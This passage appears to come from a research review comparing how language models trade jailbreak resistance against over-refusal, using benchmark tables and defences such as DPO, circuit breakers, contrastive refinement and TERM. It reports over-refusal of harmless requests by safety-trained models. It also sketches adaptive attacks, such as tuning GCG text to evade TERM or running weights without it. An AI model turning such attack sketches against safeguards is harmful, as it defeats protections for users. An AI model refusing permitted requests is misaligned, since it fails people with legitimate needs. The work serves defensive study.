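| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 23 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | 38 | 11 |
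| GPT-4o (closed) | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The open-weight models that best resist PAIR, Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, refuse more harmless prompts than most. Their refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts. On OR-Bench, gpt-oss 120B looks almost unusable for sensitive topics, but it refused only 13% of the new prompts. The new prompts are probably the better guide, because the annotators agreed almost completely that the sampled ones were harmless, and the prompts weren't selected for having been refused by leading models.

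Qwen3.5 27B and gpt-oss 120B also answered about 96% of the clearly harmless prompts in another of the four sets, slightly more than Llama 3.3 70B did. The harmless prompts they refuse are therefore mostly ones that look dangerous. People who ask about security, medicine or crime for legitimate reasons would notice these refusals much more than most users.

Claude Haiku 4.5 looks like an exception to the trade-off on OR-Bench, but not on a set called WildGuard. It resisted 96% of PAIR attacks and refused only 19% of the OR-Bench prompts, but it answered just 76% of WildGuard's harmless prompts, the lowest share among the 20 models with published details. Its average over the four sets, 82.3, is only slightly better than Qwen3.5 27B's 79.6.

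Across all 121 models, Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the jailbreak score and the over-refusal score (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). A higher over-refusal score means fewer needless refusals, so models that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests. This trade-off is modest, with differences in over-refusal accounting for about 15% of the variance in jailbreak scores. The jailbreak score averages PAIR with two tests that do not adapt to the target model.

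The relationship looks stronger with PAIR alone. Among the 20 models with detailed results, the correlation between resisting PAIR and answering OR-Bench prompts is about −0.69, or −0.63 if the five Qwen3.5 models count as one. These figures probably overstate the trade-off, because the 20 models are those with the best overall scores. Those scores include both jailbreak resistance and over-refusal, so a model that does badly on both is unlikely to be among them.

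The over-refusal score had an even weaker correlation with aiXamine's safety score (−0.22). The likely reason, according to SSP-Bench, is that the safety score averages two kinds of tests. Seven of the nine tests measure whether a model refuses harmful prompts, and the other two measure whether its output contains harmful language. Qwen3.5 27B scored at least 98.8 on each of the seven but only 42 and 31 on the other two, so its average understates how readily it refuses.

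### Comparisons within model families

Refusing many harmless requests does not by itself make a model robust. Claude Haiku 3.5 refused twice as many of the new harmless prompts as Qwen3.5 27B, but it resisted less than half as many PAIR attacks. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model, refused more harmless prompts on average than Qwen3.5 27B, but scored 45.6 on aiXamine's jailbreak tests, where Qwen3.5 27B scored 99.5.

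Models of different sizes or generations within a family give a better idea of whether the two properties have to move together. Higher scores are better in both columns:

| Model | Jailbreak resistance | Willingness to answer harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 54.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 98.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 99.5 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67.0 | 73.8 |
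| Gemma 3 27B | 48.0 | 94.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.6 | 85.3 |

In Qwen3.5, both scores rose with size. The larger models are evidently better at distinguishing harmful requests, even disguised ones, from harmless ones. The smallest models may be too weak to tell them apart.

Gemma 3's drop in jailbreak resistance, which Mitra's tests also found, may have another explanation. Gemma 3 27B was much more willing to answer harmless prompts than Gemma 2 27B, so Google may have raised the threshold for refusing, which would have both reduced over-refusal and made jailbreaks easier. A change of threshold can't explain Gemma 4 31B's results, though, because that model was better than Gemma 2 at both answering harmless prompts and resisting jailbreaks.

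Gemma 3 also shows why a model that distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts well may still be vulnerable to prompts adapted to it. On the new prompts from SSP-Bench, Gemma 3 27B responded safely to 85.5% of the harmful ones and refused only 0.3% of the harmless ones. If safe responses count as refusals, its $d'$ is about 3.8, higher than Qwen3.5 27B's 3.4. Yet Qwen3.5 scored twice as high on the jailbreak tests. An attack changes how a harmful request looks to the model, so a model that separates harmful from harmless requests well without an attack may not do so during one.

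### Over-refusal and other attacks

In their prompt-defence study, Wang and colleagues placed all 450 XSTest prompts in jailbreak templates. Llama 2 7B refused 83.4% of them and Qwen3 8B refused 42.8%. The study presents these high rates as a sign of over-refusal, but 200 of the prompts are harmful, so many of the refusals were correct. Others may have been reactions to the template instead of the question inside it.

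None of these comparisons measures over-refusal alongside GCG or another gradient-guided attack. Combining the audit with HarmBench allows a rough comparison of two models, but the result depends on which harmless prompts are used. GCG succeeded more than twice as often against Baichuan 2 7B as against Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 refused more of the harmless OR-Bench prompts (10.4% against 5.6%), as expected if more robust models refuse more harmless requests. But on the harmless prompts in ToxiGen, a set of statements about demographic groups, Baichuan 2 refused 23.1% and Llama 2 refused 6.6%.

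## Whether robustness can be raised without losing helpfulness

Researchers can measure how much helpfulness a model loses when it is made more robust by changing one model and testing it before and after. Comparisons between existing models cannot show this, because the models differ in many other ways. A full test would include attacks on both versions and check whether the changed model refuses more harmless requests, gives vaguer or otherwise worse answers to the requests it accepts, or scores lower on ordinary tasks such as mathematics. R2D2, for example, often refused harmless requests and lost points on a conversation test.

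A defence can make a model refuse harmless requests or give worse answers, and a test for one problem can miss the other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, describe one kind of training that raised Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 40% to 90%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by only 0.4 points. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, report the opposite pattern for ROSE, a defence that changes how a model chooses each token. With ROSE, Llama 3.1 8B refused under 10% of such harmless requests, but a judge preferred its answers to the undefended model's only 2.8% of the time, when equal quality would give 50%.

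### The same models before and after safety training

Zhang and colleagues applied eight kinds of safety training to three chat models. They tested each result with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and other attacks, and with three sets of harmless look-alikes. These are the average rates, in percent, for four of the eight:

| Training | Llama 3 8B, attacks succeed | Llama 3 8B, harmless refused | Mistral 7B, attacks succeed | Mistral 7B, harmless refused | Qwen2.5 7B, attacks succeed | Qwen2.5 7B, harmless refused |
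|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 13.7 | 40.3 | 46.1 | 13.5 | 18.1 | 15.1 |
| DPO | 5.2 | 55.9 | 16.9 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 56.8 |
| NPO (trains away from harmful replies) | 2.6 | 89.8 | 5.3 | 68.3 | 7.4 | 55.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 7.5 | 45.2 | 9.3 | 37.5 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 8.6 | 25.4 | 12.2 | 21.0 | 17.1 | 14.8 |

Most of the gains in robustness came with more over-refusal. On Qwen2.5, DPO cut GCG's success rate from 18.1% to 0.5% and PAIR's from 22.2% to 4.7%, but the model then refused nearly four times as many harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

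Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the models' activations, where look-alikes sit closer to harmful requests than ordinary requests do. Training that changes how a model handles harmful requests therefore affects the look-alikes too. Their method modifies circuit breakers so that harmful examples count for less if they resemble look-alikes. If $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between example $i$ and the average look-alike, its weight within a batch is

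$$w_i = \frac{e^{-s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-s_j/T}}$$

where $T$ controls how much the weights differ. With $T = 1$ and two examples whose similarities are 0.8 and 0.2, the first gets 35% of the weight and the second 65%. The method also uses examples in which a refusal follows the first few words of a harmful reply, much like Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

On Llama 3, this method was the only one of the eight that reduced both attack success and over-refusal. Scores on MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems) hardly changed. Robustness therefore rose with no measured loss of helpfulness, although the researchers did not compare the quality of open-ended answers. The gain depended on the attack. GCG's success rate halved, from 13.8% to 6.9%, but PAIR's rose slightly, from 12.1% to 12.6%. On Mistral, the method blocked many more attacks but raised over-refusal by 7.5 points. On Qwen2.5,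 it had little effect.

Some of the drop in over-refusal on Llama 3 may have occurred because the test prompts resembled those used to compute the average for look-alike prompts. That average came from 1,000 OR-Bench prompts, and refusals fell most on OR-Bench's hard set, from 65.2% to 39.0%. They also fell on FalseReject, a separate set, from 44.4% to 24.8%, but not on a third set, PHTest.

The sensitivity index $d'$ helps to show whether a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refuses more readily. If every failed attack counts as a refusal, Zhang and colleagues' method raised $d'$ from about 1.3 to 2.0 on Llama 3 and from 1.2 to 2.0 on Mistral. DPO raised it only to 1.5 on Llama 3, and lowered it from 1.2 to 0.7 on Mistral and from 1.9 to 1.4 on Qwen2.5. DPO therefore seems to have made the models refuse more harmless requests as well as more harmful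 ones.

An attacker could probably do better than these tests suggest. The researchers list PAIR among their benchmarks, so its prompts may come from earlier searches against other models. Their weighting also trains the model least on the harmful requests that look most harmless, so an attacker has a reason to reword requests to look harmless.

### Training with harmless look-alikes

A more direct remedy for over-refusal is to train the model on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for the prompts of this kind nearest to what they call the safety decision boundary, where a model switches between answering and refusing. They computed the direction in a model's activations from harmful prompts to harmless ones that models often refuse, and picked the new prompts furthest along it. They then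 ran DPO on 2,400 of these prompts, with GPT-4o's answer as the preferred reply and the model's own as the rejected one.

DPO training on prompts near the refusal boundary reduced refusals only slightly. On OR-Bench's hard set, Llama 2's refusal rate fell from 76.5% to 73.8% and Qwen2.5's from 52.3% to 49.5%. Training on ordinary OR-Bench prompts lowered the rates to 75.1% and 50.8%, so choosing prompts near the boundary lowered each rate by only 1.3 percentage points more. One possible reason for the small effect is that the models already answered many of the training prompts. In those cases DPO compared two answers, which teaches a model to write like GPT-4o but not to refuse less. Pan and colleagues did not report attack success or general ability after the training.

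Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, argue that look-alikes should come before refusal training. When a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt $x$, its probability of refusing another prompt $x'$ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity $K$:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

$K$ measures how much a weight change that affects the first token of the reply to $x$ also affects the first token of the reply to $x'$. The researchers found that $K$ was high between harmful prompts and look-alikes and stayed high throughout ordinary refusal training. Refusal can even spread to plain questions. Partway through its training, Qwen2.5 1.5B's probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10%.

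Their method, contrastive refinement, first trains the model to separate the two kinds of prompt. At a middle layer, it pulls together the activations for prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those for prompts of different kinds, while the later layers stay frozen. The model then goes through ordinary refusal training. The researchers compared this method with refusal training alone, refusal training with look-alikes mixed in, and a method called Surgical, which removes a "false refusal" direction from the trained model's activations. All figures are percentages. The last column shows how often a judge preferred each model's answers to those of the model with refusal training alone.

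| Model and method | OR-Bench answered | PHTest answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts | MMLU | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, refusal training | 34 | 80 | 95 | 71 | 50.0 |
| With look-alikes mixed in | 53 | 83 | 95 | 72 | 49.9 |
| Surgical | 71 | 89 | 93 | 71 | 35.7 |
| Contrastive refinement | 71 | 91 | 94 | 70 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 59 | 85 | 93 | 61 | 50.0 |
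| With look-alikes mixed in | 59 | 85 | 91 | 60 | 49.7 |
| Surgical | 53 | 85 | 91 | 60 | 46.2 |
| Contrastive refinement | 85 | 90 | 91 | 59 | 46.0 |

Contrastive refinement let both models answer many more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while lowering their safety scores by at most two points. The harmless prompts used for training came from XSTest, not from either test in the table, so familiarity with the prompts does not explain the gain. But both models' answers got worse, and Llama 3 lost five or six points on two sets of science questions. On Qwen2.5, Surgical reduced over-refusal about as much but lowered answer quality much more, which a test that only counts refusals would not detect.

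Lu and colleagues measured safety with 938 fixed harmful prompts and did not run the automated attacks GCG or PAIR. Their results therefore show that a model can refuse fewer harmless requests while still refusing ordinary harmful ones, but not that it would keep refusing harmful requests under attack. A suitable attack would search for wording that moves a harmful request into the part of the activation space occupied by harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

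### Rewarding safe replies that are not refusals

Reinforcement learning can count several goals in one reward. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Qwen's developers trained Qwen3-4B-SafeRL. Their simpler reward was 1 if a safety classifier found both the written reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The released model used a hybrid reward that also includes a helpfulness score $h$ from a second model:

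$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10, h) & \text{if the reasoning or answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5, h) & \text{if the answer is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a helpfulness score of 2, an unsafe reply earns −10, a refusal −5 and a safe answer 2. The developers tested both rewards on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Arena-Hard measures answer quality, AIME mathematics and GPQA scientific knowledge. All figures are percentages:

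| Mode and reward | Safe replies | Refusals | Arena-Hard | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, original | 47.5 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 41.7 |
| No reasoning, safety only | 99.7 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 42.0 |
| No reasoning, hybrid | 86.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 40.8 |
| Reasoning, original | 43.8 | 6.5 | 13.7 | 65.6 | 55.9 |
| Reasoning, safety only | 99.7 | 95.2 | 11.7 | 66.3 | 53.1 |
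| Reasoning, hybrid | 83.4 | 6.2 | 16.6 | 63.5 | 51.2 |

The safety-only reward produced a model that refused almost everything, yet its mathematics scores rose slightly. With the hybrid reward, safe replies nearly doubled and answer quality improved, but GPQA fell by 4.7 points in reasoning mode. The developers consider general capability preserved, which is fair for most of the tests but understates the drop on GPQA.

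The refusal column is harder to interpret. A rate of 5.3% does not correspond to a whole number of the 210 harmless prompts, so the column probably covers the harmful prompts too. If so, it mixes over-refusal with appropriate refusals, and the low rate suggests that the trained model rarely refuses even harmful requests and usually gives some other safe reply. Training encouraged this, because all the training prompts were harmful and the reward penalized every refusal, including justified ones.

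The training and test prompts both came from the WildJailbreak collection, so the safety gain is mainly evidence about prompts of that kind. The developers' tests did not include an automated search, so they could not have revealed the rise in GCG's success rate that Ehghaghi and colleagues found.

Other reward designs penalize refusals only where an answer would be appropriate. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) gives 1.5 points for a safe reply to a harmful prompt, whether or not it is a refusal. For a sensitive but acceptable prompt, a safe reply earns 0.5 points and complying earns 1 more. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* scores responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless ones for completing the task. It reports a better balance between safety and task completion than with a single preference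 reward for all prompts.

### Safe partial answers

A model can also give the harmless part of what someone wants and leave out the rest. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward for this that is high only when a reply is both safe and helpful. An unsafe reply scores zero however helpful it is, and a bare refusal scores low, but a refusal that suggests a useful alternative can score well. OpenAI tested the method on its own closed models.

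There is much less evidence for open-weight models. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* added 524 examples about self-harm, a topic on which a flat refusal can do harm. The researchers found that these examples were enough to teach the model to reply supportively, even when the request was disguised. This is encouraging, but self-harm is unusual because the person asking is often the one at risk. A partial answer about malware, by contrast, has to leave out details that an attacker can keep asking for.

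*DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that read images as well as text and found that they rarely gave safe partial answers. Qwen models did so in only 3–4% of cases, and often stopped doing so after small changes to the input. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model did well before such changes but much worse after them. The GPT-5 models, the best group, averaged 7.9%. The tests did not search for jailbreaks.

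### Changing activations during the reply

Some defences leave the weights alone and intervene while the model writes. TERM, the method that Dang and colleagues propose, watches how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. For attention weights $p_i$ over $n$ tokens, it computes the normalized entropy

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 0 if all the attention is on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. TERM measures this at one layer while the model reads the prompt, and again as it writes. A sustained rise increases a running signal $C_t$ between 0 and 1. TERM then multiplies what that layer adds to the most recent tokens by

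$$\omega_t = \max(-1,\ 1 - \beta C_t)$$

With $\beta = 9$, the setting used for Llama 3.1 8B, the layer works normally when $C_t$ is 0 and contributes nothing when $C_t$ is about 0.11. When $C_t$ is about 0.22 or higher, the layer's contribution is fully reversed.

The researchers tested seven kinds of attack and measured over-refusal on XSTest and a similar set called OKTest. All figures are percentages, and the last column compares the defended model's answers with the undefended model's.

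| Model | Attacks blocked | Over-refusal | GSM8K | MMLU | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.14 | 5.60 | 86.88 | 70.82 | 50.00 |
| With TERM | 97.00 | 1.43 | 84.15 | 70.09 | 50.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.43 | 5.00 | 91.13 | 73.84 | 50.00 |
| With TERM | 98.43 | 0.60 | 87.34 | 73.70 | 51.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.29 | 13.73 | 88.25 | 73.76 | 50.00 |
| With TERM | 89.29 | 6.77 | 88.17 | 73.80 | 48.76 |

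Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 all blocked far more attacks and refused fewer harmless requests. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 lost about three or four points on GSM8K in the process. Gemma 2 had no clear loss on any measure, though its answers were slightly less popular.

The results were less favourable on some other models. On Gemma 3 4B, TERM raised the share of attacks blocked from 42.7% to 63.3%, but over-refusal rose from 8.7% to 11.7%. On Qwen3 14B, the share blocked rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, and over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 7.4%. Of all the attack prompts tested on Qwen3 14B, TERM blocked 15.9% that had previously worked but let through 8.6% that the model had previously blocked.

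The best figures are also open to doubt because the researchers may have tuned their method on XSTest, the same test they used to measure over-refusal. On Llama 3.1, the settings behind the main results had the lowest XSTest over-refusal, or tied for the lowest, in the researchers' comparisons of alternatives. Intervening at the last layer instead made the model refuse more than 96% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

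One of the attacks hides requests in a cipher. The undefended Llama 3.1 blocked none of these prompts but, oddly, two deliberately weakened versions of TERM blocked 99% of them, despite blocking no more than 20% of the prompts from two other attacks. Either a slight disturbance stops the model from reading ciphers, or the figure for the undefended model comes from a different setup. A variant of the running signal flagged almost no jailbreak prompts when the researchers tested it as a detector, so it is unclear why the signal helps TERM treat harmful and harmless requests differently.

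A comparison of TERM with AlphaSteer, another method that alters activations, shows the usual trade-off between robustness and helpfulness. On Gemma 2, AlphaSteer blocked 99.3% of attempts across the six attacks tested on both methods, while TERM blocked 89.2%. But AlphaSteer also refused 20.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 5.2% for TERM.

Dang and colleagues used the same attack prompts against every defence and left adaptive attacks to future work. GCG's added text, for instance, came from a search that did not account for TERM. An attacker could run a new search with TERM switched on and favour text that keeps the attention entropy near its starting level. Someone who has downloaded the weights could skip that search and run the model without TERM.
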